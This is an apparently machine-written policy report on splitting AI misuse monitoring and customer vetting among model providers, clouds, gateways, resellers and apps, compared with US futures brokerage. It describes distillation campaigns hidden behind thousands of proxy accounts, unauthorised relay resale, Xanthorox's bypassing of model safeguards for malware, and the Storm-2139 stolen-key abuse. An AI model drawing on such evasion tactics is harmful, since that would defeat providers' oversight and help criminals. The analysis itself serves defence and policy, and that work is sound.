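# Dividing misuse monitoring and customer vetting between AI model providers, resellers and applications

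## The chain from model provider to user, and from futures exchange to customer

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, come from a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These model providers sell access to their models, but many people use them through an intermediary, meaning any firm between the model provider and the person who uses the model. The end user is the person or organisation whose request the model finally answers.

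AI model providers use customer vetting and misuse monitoring to try to keep their models away from people who would do harm with them. Customer vetting, also called know-your-customer or KYC, means checking who a customer is and whether they may have access, before or during service. Misuse monitoring means examining requests, outputs and account behaviour for prohibited use, and acting on the findings. A provider that sells directly to users can do both itself. When several companies stand between the provider and the user, it is much less clear which company should do what, or which should be responsible when a check fails. Futures brokerage in the United States has had to divide similar duties between large brokers and the small firms that bring them customers, so it is a reasonable place to look for ideas.

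### One request and four companies

Suppose a student subscribes to a small homework app and asks it for a program that steals saved passwords from other people's browsers. The app has no model of its own, so it forwards the request to OpenRouter, which offers many providers' models through one connection. OpenRouter passes it to Amazon Bedrock, the service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs other companies' models, and Bedrock runs it on Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model from Anthropic. The example is invented, but OpenRouter can send requests to Bedrock. Pydantic, which makes tools for software developers, lists Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure and Anthropic itself among the hosts available to OpenRouter.

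The company that runs the app knows the student better than anyone else in the chain. It has a login, probably an email address and a payment record, and perhaps a history of everything the student has asked. It can refuse the request or close the account, but it may have only two employees and nobody who reads the logs.

OpenRouter knows the app's owner. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) is a contract with the account holder, who must hold its own customers to each model's terms and is responsible for what they do. Opening an account may take little more than an email address, and the holder can pay by card or from a cryptocurrency wallet. The student's text passes through OpenRouter's systems, and OpenRouter reserves the right to screen and block it, but does not store prompts for long unless the account holder opts in or a feature needs storage. OpenRouter has very little information about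 the student. It tries to tell the model's host which country a request came from, but if the app calls from its own server, this may only be the server's country. The app can also attach a safety identifier, a stable code, usually a hash, that shows which of an intermediary's end users sent a request. Where a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter folds that code into a hashed identity and never forwards the raw value. If the app sends no code, OpenRouter probably can't stop the student without stopping the whole app.

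AWS knows the Bedrock account holder, which here is OpenRouter. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, when automated checks find a possible violation, AWS may email questions to the account holder and may suspend one that does not reply. For Fable 5.2, AWS's *Data retention* provides for keeping prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, during which AWS staff may review them. AWS can therefore hold the student's incriminating text but have no way to tell that it came from a student or a homework app.

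Anthropic built the model but receives none of this text. It has influence through its agreement with AWS. AWS says that some providers require human review as a condition of access to their models, including Fable 5.2. Anthropic can set such conditions and can presumably withdraw the model, but it cannot pick out this student.

Small changes to the case would change which company, if any, keeps the text. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 first appeared on Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30-day retention and human review. The setting still exists, but AWS has since changed it so that it shares nothing. AWS keeps no text for the older Claude Opus 4.8, and for most OpenAI models on Bedrock it keeps only the traffic that an automated classifier flags.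 If OpenRouter had sent the request straight to Anthropic, Anthropic would have received the text under OpenRouter's account, and AWS would not have been involved. A routing choice that the student never sees can therefore determine which company is able to notice misuse.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies how information is split between victims and model hosts when the harm comes from an AI agent, a program that uses a model to act on its own. A victim, such as someone whose password leaks, sees the harm but cannot tell which account is behind it. The company hosting the model sees the account and the model calls, but not what the agent does elsewhere. The paper proposes planting distinctive content where the agent will read it, then asking the host to search a narrow window of its logs for that content. A match identifies an account, which the host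 can warn, slow down, suspend or close. In the student's case, the search would lead to OpenRouter's account at AWS, and an investigator would still have to go through two companies to reach a person.

### Types of intermediary

These firms differ in whether they have a contract with the end user, can read the requests, and can cut off access.

A cloud platform runs providers' models on its own computers and sells access to them along with other computing services. Examples are Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, which Anthropic notes was formerly called Vertex AI. Google thus provides its own models and also sells access to a competitor's.

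A reseller sells direct access to a provider's model, with or without the provider's permission. An authorised reseller has that permission. A reseller can read customers' requests if they pass through its servers, but not if it handles only the contract and billing.

A gateway is a reseller that routes requests to models from several providers through one connection, as OpenRouter does. Some companies run gateway software only for their own staff, so they are not resellers, but the same visibility problem arises. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, a programming tool, that gateway traffic is billed to the owner of the credential the gateway forwards, for example to a company's Bedrock or Foundry account. That owner may be several steps removed from the person typing.

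An application wrapper, such as the homework app, is a product that sends its users' requests to another company's model to power its own features. Its maker is often the only firm in the chain that has dealt with the end user, and the companies above it rely on that. OpenAI's *Service Terms*, for instance, require a business customer to ensure that its end users use the programming interface (API) only as the documentation allows. A wrapper can be hard to distinguish from a reseller. OpenRouter lets customers build its service into their own products but forbids them to resell API access, and a product that is little more than a chat box comes close to reselling access.

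An unauthorised reseller sells access without the provider's permission, sometimes by relaying buyers' requests through its own accounts and sometimes by using stolen credentials. To the provider, its traffic can look like any other customer's.

| Type | Contract with the end user | Can read requests | Can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Only if the end user holds the cloud account | Yes, though what it keeps varies by model | The account holder, and with it everyone behind that account |
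| Authorised reseller | Usually, sometimes alongside the provider | Only if traffic runs through its servers | Its own customers |
| Gateway | With people who hold their own accounts, seldom with an app's users | Yes, at least in passing | An account, or one user if the app sends identifiers |
| Application wrapper | Yes | Yes | The individual user |
| Unauthorised reseller | An informal deal at best | Yes, if it relays the traffic | Its own buyers |

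Much of the policy writing about firms downstream of a model provider concerns those that modify the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), for example, covers firms that do so by fine-tuning (further training), scaffolding (software built around the model) or other means, but not firms that use a model as it is. Its scope would include a wrapper with elaborate scaffolding, but not a plain wrapper or a gateway.

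Williams and colleagues' reasoning still bears on the plain wrapper. They doubt that regulating every downstream developer directly is practical, because there are so many and they vary so much, and they expect that rules on the upstream provider will be necessary. The few large firms at the top cannot do all the vetting and monitoring, though. A provider can limit modifications by restricting what its own service permits, but it has no comparable way to learn who the student is unless a firm further down finds out and passes the information up.

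### The duties

"Responsibility for misuse" covers at least six jobs, and the student's case gives little reason to think one firm should do them all.

Someone has to decide which intermediaries may sell or pass on access. In the example, Anthropic decides whether AWS may offer its model, and OpenRouter decides whether to accept the app. Vetting customers comes next and is easiest for a firm that deals with them directly. Monitoring use requires access to the text of requests, or at least to the pattern of an account's behaviour. A firm that sees many accounts can notice patterns that a single app would miss.

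Reporting means telling the provider, another intermediary, the authorities or a victim what the firm has found. More than one firm can be responsible for reporting the same material. OpenRouter acknowledges that it is legally required to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and AWS states that it may also file such reports.

Monitoring ordinarily includes cutting off access, but the two are worth separating because the firm that spots a problem may not be able to act on it precisely. AWS could find the password-stealing request and suspend OpenRouter, but that would stop all of OpenRouter's Bedrock traffic. Only the app could remove the student without affecting other users. The last job is paying for harm. A small app may know its users best but have almost no money, so a rule that makes the best-informed firm pay could leave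 victims without compensation.

### The futures chain

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. In its fiscal year 2025 report (hosted by Brookings, 2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of these markets, gives the example of a speculator who buys December wheat expecting it to be worth more by December than the contract price. Futures trading began with crops, but their share of trading on exchanges fell from 64 percent in 1980 to 2 percent by 2025. Most of the rest in 2025 was in contracts on things like stock indexes, energy and currencies.

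Futures trade on an exchange, and a clearing house substitutes its own credit for the buyer's and the seller's, so neither relies on the other to pay. An ordinary customer reaches the exchange and clearing house through a futures commission merchant (FCM), a registered broker that holds customers' money and carries their futures accounts. Some customers reach the FCM through an introducing broker (IB), a registered firm that finds customers and takes orders but leaves the accounts and money to the FCM. Under the CFTC's definitions, both kinds of firm solicit or accept orders, but only the FCM accepts the money, securities or property that back the trades. Salespeople at either firm, and their supervisors, are called "associated persons".

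The chain is overseen by the CFTC, a government agency, and the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's own organisation. According to the NFA's *2025 Annual Review* (2025), the CFTC has front-line oversight of exchanges and clearing houses, while the NFA has front-line oversight of registered firms and individuals. The CFTC also supervises the NFA. The NFA handles registration on the CFTC's behalf, investigates applicants' backgrounds before admitting them, and disciplines firms. According to the CFTC, every registered FCM and introducing broker must be an NFA member. In June 2025 the NFA had 2,831 members, 37,057 associates and 512 employees.

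The same three tests work here. A customer who comes through an introducing broker normally has an account on the FCM's books, so the FCM also deals with that customer. It can see the orders, positions and money, and it can refuse further trades. The introducing broker usually knows the customer better but has less control. Two arrangements change this. An omnibus account pools the business of another firm's many customers in one account at a broker, so the broker carrying it may see the trades without the names. A guarantee agreement makes an FCM jointly liable for an introducing broker's obligations to customers under futures law.

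### Why compare them, and where the comparison may fail

Futures markets are an appealing comparison mainly because small sellers stand between customers and a few large firms that control access, much as apps and gateways stand between users and a few model providers and cloud platforms. According to the CFTC's *FY 2024 Agency Financial Report* (2024), the United States had 62 FCMs in September 2024, against 909 introducing brokers and 37,899 associated persons, or roughly 15 introducing brokers for each FCM. Customer funds are more concentrated than those counts suggest. *Data Spotlight* (2026), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, puts them at $442.7 billion across 52 firms in February 2026, with about a sixth at JP Morgan Securities. Some FCMs are much smaller, such as Robinhood Derivatives, which held around $159 million. Futures regulators have also had to work out which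 checks the small firm can do and which the large one must do.

The comparison could fail in several places. Much of futures regulation protects customers from brokers, and the National Futures Association's mission includes protecting investors, while vetting and monitoring for AI misuse mostly protect outsiders from the customer. Brokers' checks against money laundering are a closer match, since there too the customer is the possible wrongdoer. The incentives also differ. A futures commission merchant can lose its own money when a customer cannot cover a loss, so it has a reason to watch the account even without a regulator. A model provider that serves a harmful request has already collected its fee, and any harm to the provider from lawsuits, regulation or bad publicity comes later and is less certain.

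It is also unclear which AI company corresponds to the FCM. When Anthropic sells directly to an app, Anthropic looks like the FCM because it holds the customer's account and can cut off access. In the student's case, AWS has that position, and Anthropic is more like an exchange or clearing house that sets conditions for the firms it admits. OpenRouter's account at AWS pools many apps and their users, so it resembles an omnibus account more than a set of introduced customers. A duty that relies on an FCM knowing each customer by name may not carry over to a platform that can see only the gateway.

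## How misuse has passed through intermediaries

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying the abilities of its Claude models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but these campaigns broke Anthropic's terms of service, and Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China.

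MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The laboratories reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access to frontier models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once across Anthropic's own service and third-party clouds, and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A single large customer could therefore appear to be thousands of separate ones.

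The totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which is not much for someone who programs with Claude every day. Anthropic also notes that a typical prompt could look harmless on its own. A single account or request therefore might not stand out, and the pattern becomes clear only when someone compares many accounts.

This may not be misuse in the same sense as the student's password stealer. The most direct victim is Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping competitors. Anthropic argues that the harm is wider because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to develop biological weapons. Even if that argument is wrong, a network that carries this much forbidden traffic could carry other kinds too, although openly harmful requests might set off a provider's filters sooner.

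Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's conclusions because it did not publish the underlying records, but other sources support the general account. OpenAI had made similar accusations by April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes a White House memo on "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

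In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's list. They reported that the six had made millions of requests to US models through providers' own services, clouds, aggregators that obscure user metadata, and grey-market proxies. The agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own reports, so the advisory is probably not fully independent confirmation. Google (2026) reported frequent attempts to extract its models' abilities by private companies all over the world, not just in China.

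All these reports describe misuse that somebody detected. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the 24,000 accounts were most of the fraudulent ones or a small part of them. A provider that improves its detection will report more misuse even if nothing else has changed, and one that reports none may not have looked for it.

### Four kinds of failure

From Anthropic's position, it was deceived into accepting customers who were not who they claimed to be. In other cases, someone uses stolen credentials to get into a genuine customer's account. A complicit intermediary knowingly passes on forbidden use and may exist for that purpose, while a careless one means no harm but leaves its access open to people who do.

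One case can involve several of these. The proxy services that deceived Anthropic were also complicit, and thieves can get credentials from a careless firm. They are still worth separating because a different check might have worked against each.

The obvious way to protect a provider from being deceived is for the company that opens the account to vet the customer. That company is Anthropic for its own service and the cloud platform for accounts there. Anthropic responded to the campaigns by strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes fraudsters used most. But if thousands of fake accounts each look like a small, ordinary customer, a check strict enough to stop them will also burden many honest small customers.

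Monitoring across accounts offers a second chance to catch misuse, but the model provider and cloud providers need each other to do it. If a network of accounts splits its traffic between Anthropic and a cloud provider, each company sees only part of the pattern. For this reason, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud providers and aggregators. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with cloud providers, other AI labs and the authorities.

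### The size of the resale market

Published figures for the unauthorised resale market count different things. The largest comes from Team Cymru, a security company that counted servers passing requests on to AI models. It confirmed 10,867 of them in eight days of scanning data, and its total later passed 80,000. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives the later total in its headline and just over 10,800 in its summary. The smaller number is better documented, because the published breakdown by software describes those first 10,867 servers. The increase could reflect a growing market, a longer search, or both.

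Neither figure is a number of resellers or customers, because one relay server can have many users and one business can run many servers. A relay pools several accounts and gives its customers their own keys. Team Cymru looked closely at a cluster of 304 relays hosted in the United States. Over 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to it, or about 13 per relay. In eight days in late August, they uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7.

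The count could also miss much of the market, because the scan may overlook relays that run other software. Almost all of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two related open-source programs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 unauthorised resellers and found that 11 ran on open-source systems for pooling and redistributing model access, mainly two other programs.

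Team Cymru could see the traffic but not the prompts or answers. Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic and got about 1.4 gigabytes back. Markovic reports that this might indicate large-scale automated querying, but the researchers could not confirm distillation. A programming tool that resends long files with every request would also upload far more than it downloads. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, adds that the 100 servers Team Cymru sampled carried mostly Chinese traffic to Western AI services. Some of this traffic was apparently meant to get around regional bans, and some resembled distillation.

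The best evidence from the two sides of this market cannot be combined into an estimate of how much misuse passes through resellers. Anthropic could examine the requests but found only the networks it recognised, while Team Cymru found servers but did not know what people were asking.

Prices suggest that many resellers do not pay for what they sell. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) tracks 49 relays. The cheapest sold access at a median of 97.8 percent below the official price. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. The software developer Willison (2026), summarising Lenhard's investigation, lists abused free trials, other companies' unprotected support chatbots and stolen credit cards among the resellers' sources.

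The trade is fairly open. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, describes resellers who advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment in yuan, including about six in one Beijing office building. The figure for the building seems to come from one occupant cited in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, surveyed 100 proxy services for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) and found that 40 percent accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose in the days after US companies released new models. This would fit MiniMax's quick switch, but Chainalysis could not confirm the cause.

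Many buyers probably just want a model they cannot otherwise get or afford. Zhang and colleagues started with papers from two 2024 AI conferences and found 92 whose published code called a language model through an API, 21 of which used an unauthorised reseller. They then traced the same resellers through other published code, which brought the total to 187 papers. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

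These customers may not get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model connections at three of the resellers by comparing their answers with those of known models, and 11 failed the comparison. Some traffic to a reseller may therefore never reach a frontier model, in which case even a perfect count of relay customers would overstate the number using one. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reported that China's Ministry of State Security had warned developers about privacy breaches and illicit data trading on these platforms.

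An unauthorised reseller is a complicit intermediary, so it makes little sense to rely on it to vet or monitor its customers. A provider can decide which firms may resell its models, but that process doesn't screen resellers that never apply. The provider or cloud has to detect reselling from how accounts behave and then close them. Outsiders can help detect it, as Team Cymru did when it gave affected providers the addresses of the relays it found. Closing accounts may have only a brief effect, since Anthropic found that the networks replaced banned accounts.

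### Applications built for abuse

Some complicit intermediaries sell a finished product. The sellers of Xanthorox marketed it as an independent AI platform for producing phishing messages, malware and ransomware. In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox depended on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed, which makes it an application wrapper in the terms used here. The models included Google's own Gemini, according to the legal blog Alston Privacy.

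The homework app's owner might stop the student if anyone showed them the request. Xanthorox's owners had no such reason to act, because they were selling help with harmful requests. Misuse monitoring by the companies running the models could have stopped it. They had a better chance here than with distillation, because a request for ransomware is suspicious by itself. But Xanthorox used several companies' models, so each company probably saw only part of the traffic, and a ban by one might have moved its share to the others. Reporting between providers would therefore matter almost as much as monitoring.

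Google also described HonestCue, malware that uses Gemini to generate code that fetches and runs a second piece of malware. This application has no customers to vet, so the only identity a provider could check is that of whoever holds the account or key behind the requests.

Cimpanu reports that some relays power "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. These apps can add another company to the chain. The app's maker and the relay are then both complicit, and the model provider may know only the account that the relay is using. Cimpanu does not say how many of these apps there are, so their share of the relay market is unclear.

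### Stolen keys and the Storm-2139 case

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys, the secret codes that let software call a model, to produce prohibited content on its Azure OpenAI Service. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the people responsible stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used the service to make thousands of harmful images, some of them non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. These are allegations in a lawsuit, but Microsoft had direct access to its own records of the accounts.

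Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) divides its members into creators, providers and users. Creators built the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users made the images. The group therefore had its own small distribution chain, with providers acting as resellers.

Microsoft filed the suit in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to the docket entry in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). It first sued ten unidentified people, and the court allowed it to seize a website that the group relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

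The number of people who used the service is uncertain. One email to Microsoft's lawyers described a proxy with over 3,500 users, but several of the people who wrote to the lawyers were suspected members of the group trying to blame one another. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* says the seizure cut off the group's revenue. Evidence from outside Microsoft would be needed to know whether the users stopped or found another supplier.

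Stricter customer vetting by Microsoft would have done little, because the companies whose keys the group stole were real customers. Those companies were responsible first for keeping their keys secure, and Microsoft was then responsible for monitoring how their accounts behaved. Microsoft discovered the theft through the prohibited content, but that would not always work. It lists three alleged users who gained unlawful access but apparently produced nothing that broke its content rules. To catch them, a provider would have to notice unusual activity on the account, such as a sudden change in the amount or source of its traffic.

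Microsoft's customer agreement does not fully settle who is responsible for misuse of a stolen key. It makes the customer responsible for end users who break the rules, but a thief probably does not count as one of the customer's end users. Microsoft could see the misuse and cut off the key, while the customer was probably better able to prevent the theft.

### Careless intermediaries

A gateway is an attractive target because it can hold keys for several model providers. Microsoft (2026) described three break-ins at different kinds of AI systems and warned that such systems can expose both providers' keys and the keys a gateway issues to its own users. A security failure at one intermediary can therefore leave several providers dealing with stolen credentials, even if their own vetting was sound.

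Attackers frequently look for these openings. Techzine reported that Pillar Security, a security company, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy systems between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. These were part of a campaign that included selling the access it obtained. The sessions are good evidence of interest in exposed AI systems, but they do not show how many real firms had their access stolen.

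Careless intermediaries can also be misused without a break-in. Lenhard came across the resale market while working as an engineer on an AI gateway. People first opened accounts in bulk to collect its free credits, and later abused its customer-support chatbot. Such a chatbot is itself an application wrapper, and without limits it can give people free general access to a model. Lenhard also heard from friends about companies losing millions of dollars a day, though that is only hearsay.

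The intermediary is best placed to prevent this. It decides how much free credit to give, where to store its keys and what its chatbot will answer, and it can watch for accounts that suddenly use far more than the rest. A provider can require basic security as a condition of access and warn the intermediary when its traffic jumps. But the provider would still need safety identifiers from the intermediary to single out the abusers.

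A careless firm at least has a financial reason to improve, since it normally pays the provider for whatever abusers use, but that reason doesn't cover every kind of misuse. When a paying subscriber asks the homework app to write password-stealing software, the request costs the app no more than an essay outline would, and the person whose passwords are stolen is not its customer.

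## Deciding who may act as an intermediary

Some intermediaries have little reason to stop misuse, so a regulator or model provider can decide beforehand which firms may act as intermediaries. US futures law does this by requiring intermediaries to register. OpenAI similarly required prior approval for applications until 2022, and in November 2026 it brought back prior approval for a narrower group of firms.

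### Registration and Bylaw 1101

An introducing broker must register before it takes customers' orders, and the NFA decides whether it is fit to do so. The NFA's Rule 501, as summarised in FindKnowDo's *NFA Issues Registration Rule Updates*, lets it refuse an applicant, register it with conditions, or later suspend or revoke its registration. The NFA must apply the fitness standards in the Commodity Exchange Act, the statute behind US futures regulation. A membership committee or subcommittee issues these orders, and each subcommittee must include at least one person from outside the NFA's member firms.

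Admission also brings continuing obligations. Under the CFTC's regulations (eCFR), a body like the NFA should hold its members to business rules at least as strict as the CFTC's own.

Firms could easily ignore registration if an unregistered firm could still find a broker to carry its customers. NFA Bylaw 1101, which dates from 1981, prevents this. According to FIA (2019), it bars NFA members from doing business with a non-member that has to register with the CFTC but has not. A notice on the website of the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes a slightly wider ban that covers any non-member that has to register. On that reading, members also could not do business with a firm that registered but never joined the NFA.

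Suppose an unregistered firm in Ohio signs up twenty farmers who want to sell wheat futures, and asks a futures commission merchant (FCM) to carry their accounts. The FCM has to find out whether the firm should be registered. If it should be and the FCM takes the business anyway, the FCM has broken a National Futures Association (NFA) rule, even if it treats the farmers well. Every other FCM is also an NFA member bound by the same rule, so the firm can't reach the market through any of them, even if the NFA has never heard of the firm.

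The bylaw probably mattered even more in its early decades. According to FIA, the CFTC made NFA membership compulsory for FCMs in 1983 but for introducing brokers only in 2015. In the 32 years between, compulsory membership for the large brokers put pressure on the small ones to join, because an introducing broker outside the NFA would have struggled to find an FCM that was free to deal with it.

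To follow the bylaw, an FCM only has to check an introducing broker's status, because the NFA has already judged its character, and an honest mistake need not be a violation. Mondaq's *NFA Clarifies Member Obligation When Transacting Customer Business With Exempt CPO/CTAs* describes an NFA notice about fund operators and trading advisers previously exempt from registration. A member that took "reasonable steps" to determine their current status would not break the bylaw. If a member did customer business in early 2017 with such a firm, and the firm had not registered and joined the NFA, the member had to promptly ask the firm whether it meant to affirm its exemption.

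These checks work best on firms that admit they have customers. A firm that trades for other people but poses as an ordinary trader might get past an FCM that asks only about registration, much as the proxy networks that resold Claude passed for ordinary customers.

### How OpenAI stopped reviewing applications

OpenAI used to decide which applications could use its models. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that it did not permit tweet and Instagram generators. In March 2021 it added detailed requirements for each type of case. By November 2021 its guidelines listed uses it would almost always approve and uses it disallowed. It reorganised the guidelines under the name "App Review" in March 2022.

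OpenAI then quickly ended this process. From 25 October 2022, developers still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for an answer, provided they followed the policies. On 9 November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register applications. It would instead monitor for violations using "a combination of automated and manual methods".

The changelog gives no reason for the change, but two are fairly obvious. The first is that reviewing an application reveals what its maker intends, which may have little to do with what its users ask for. A reviewer in 2022 would presumably have approved the homework app and learned nothing about the student who later wants to steal passwords. The makers of something like Xanthorox would have lied on the form. Monitoring at least shows what people do with the model, although it can't begin until they have access.

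The other likely reason is the number of applications. The NFA can look into the background of every introducing broker because there are only about 900 of them. There are far more applications, and a small team can build one in a weekend and change its purpose the next week. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary on OpenAI's new policy, cites an estimate that OpenRouter alone serves more than 5 million developers. Not all of them run an application with its own users, but reviewing even a few percent of them would mean over 100,000 cases.

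### The approval rule of November 2026

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required review and approval before anyone runs "a model-access intermediary platform" or another service that gives third parties direct access to its models. An application does not need approval "solely because" it uses the models for its own features. It must still follow the rest of the usage policies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026).

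OpenAI's *Business terms*, in a version from around June 2026, already forbade customers to resell or lease access to their accounts. For sellers who relay requests through pooled accounts, the new rule mostly restates a ban they were ignoring. It probably affects established gateways more, because they now have to satisfy OpenAI that they handle misuse properly.

OpenAI explained the change in its announcement *Broad access through consistent standards*, dated 21 October on its *Safety* news page. EconoTimes reports that approved partners must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate and address suspected misuse, and align enforcement across their services.

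The first duty exists because some safeguards are not built into the model. According to Huxiu, OpenAI distinguishes the protections it trains into a model, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, from those that depend on the systems and people around it. A gateway's customers get the trained protections automatically, but somebody at the gateway may have to provide the others, which include traffic monitoring, control of keys and human review.

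Investigating misuse could be difficult for a gateway that stores little text, as OpenRouter does by default. To look into an account's suspicious activity from last month, it might have to store more text or flag suspicious requests as they arrive. The policy's public wording does not make clear how much evidence OpenAI expects a partner to keep.

The duty to coordinate enforcement is less clear. EconoTimes' wording could mean only that a partner has to treat a user consistently across the partner's own products. Huxiu reads the duty much more broadly, as preventing a user banned by one gateway from simply moving to another. This broader duty would do more to stop misuse, but gateways would need a way to recognise the same person. Safety identifiers do not provide that by themselves. If each gateway generates identifiers from its own account numbers, one person will have a different identifier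 at each.

Huxiu's main example of a gateway in trouble is b.ai, which Justin Sun, founder of the Tron blockchain, launched in May 2026. It had over 2 million users by July and attracts them partly by letting them log in with a blockchain wallet and pay anonymously. Huxiu expects that b.ai will have to change substantially or give up OpenAI's models. A gateway may be able to investigate and close an anonymous account, so anonymity doesn't make the duties impossible, but closing the account achieves very little if the user can easily open another.

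Another reason to vet resellers is that their customers may need protection from them, as a broker's customers may. According to Huxiu's summary, *Your Agent Is Mine* examined 28 paid relays bought through online shops and 400 free ones. Nine injected malicious code into what they returned, 17 tried to steal planted Amazon cloud credentials, and one took cryptocurrency.

### Anthropic's ownership rule and the clouds

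Anthropic changed its usage policy in the same month, but with a different restriction. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that from 12 November, the policy bars organisations from using Claude if they are headquartered or incorporated in a region Anthropic does not support, or if they are based elsewhere but controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations in such a region. Anthropic calls this a clarification of its existing policy, which already barred use from inside those regions.

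This test depends on who owns a firm, not on its place in the chain. A Singapore company with a Chinese majority owner fails whether it runs a gateway, a homework app or a factory, even if its misuse monitoring is excellent. An American-owned gateway passes even if it never reviews its logs, though its customers must still be eligible. The rule would therefore do nothing about most careless intermediaries.

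An ownership rule is better suited to distillation, where Anthropic wants to keep particular companies away from its models. A rule based only on location would let a barred laboratory gain access through a subsidiary in a permitted country. But an ownership rule is harder to enforce, because Anthropic can check an internet address instantly but may need company records to find out who controls a shareholder. The laboratories that used proxy services also did not apply under their own names.

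Google and the large clouds are harder to compare, because their partner programmes cover much more than AI models. Huxiu reports that Fu Sheng, the head of the Chinese software company Cheetah Mobile, launched EasyRouter, a gateway to more than 40 models. Fu says his company is a certified partner of both Google Cloud and AWS and gets reseller discounts. This certification shows that a cloud provider knows the firm and wants its business, but it isn't clear that the provider also examines how the firm would deal with a customer who asks for malware.

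A gateway could also buy OpenAI's models from a cloud without opening an account with OpenAI. Huxiu thinks OpenAI could still insist on approving the gateway. The policy's wording supports that, since it refers to access to OpenAI's models and not to accounts at OpenAI. Whether a cloud's customer has to obey the policy depends on the cloud's contract. Databricks, a data platform that sells access to several companies' models, hosts a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its documentation, which suggests that at least some platforms pass the rules on. OpenAI would still probably need the cloud's help to find the gateway, because the cloud holds its account.

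### Three products near the line

OpenAI's rule depends on the difference between giving people direct access to a model and using the model to power a product. Some products are easy to classify. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, lets developers call its own hosted models or other providers' models through one connection, with logging, security and billing in its AI Gateway. This is clearly direct access, because developers can send any request they like and get the model's answer back.

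Whether a gateway needs approval depends on who uses it. A bank might install gateway software so that its own staff can reach several models under one bill. The software could do exactly what a commercial gateway does, but the bank's employees are probably not "third parties", and the bank is responsible to OpenAI as the customer. If the bank then opened the gateway to its clients, it would need approval.

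A chat app with a thin interface is much harder to classify. Such an app might consist of a text box, a menu of models and a monthly subscription, and add only a one-line instruction to each message before passing it on. Its owner could argue that the exemption applies because OpenAI's model powers the app's chat feature. But a subscriber gets almost exactly what a gateway's customer gets. The word "solely" lets OpenAI argue that the app needs approval for some reason other than integrating a model.

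One workable test is whether a customer's own software can send requests of its choosing and receive the raw answers. A gateway is designed to allow this, unlike a chat window, which is meant for a person typing. The difference matters for distillation and resale, because both need many requests and are cumbersome through a chat window, although someone could automate one. It matters much less for the student with the password stealer, who needs only one answer. A thin chat app would be exempt under this test but could still pass on nearly every harmful request that a gateway could.

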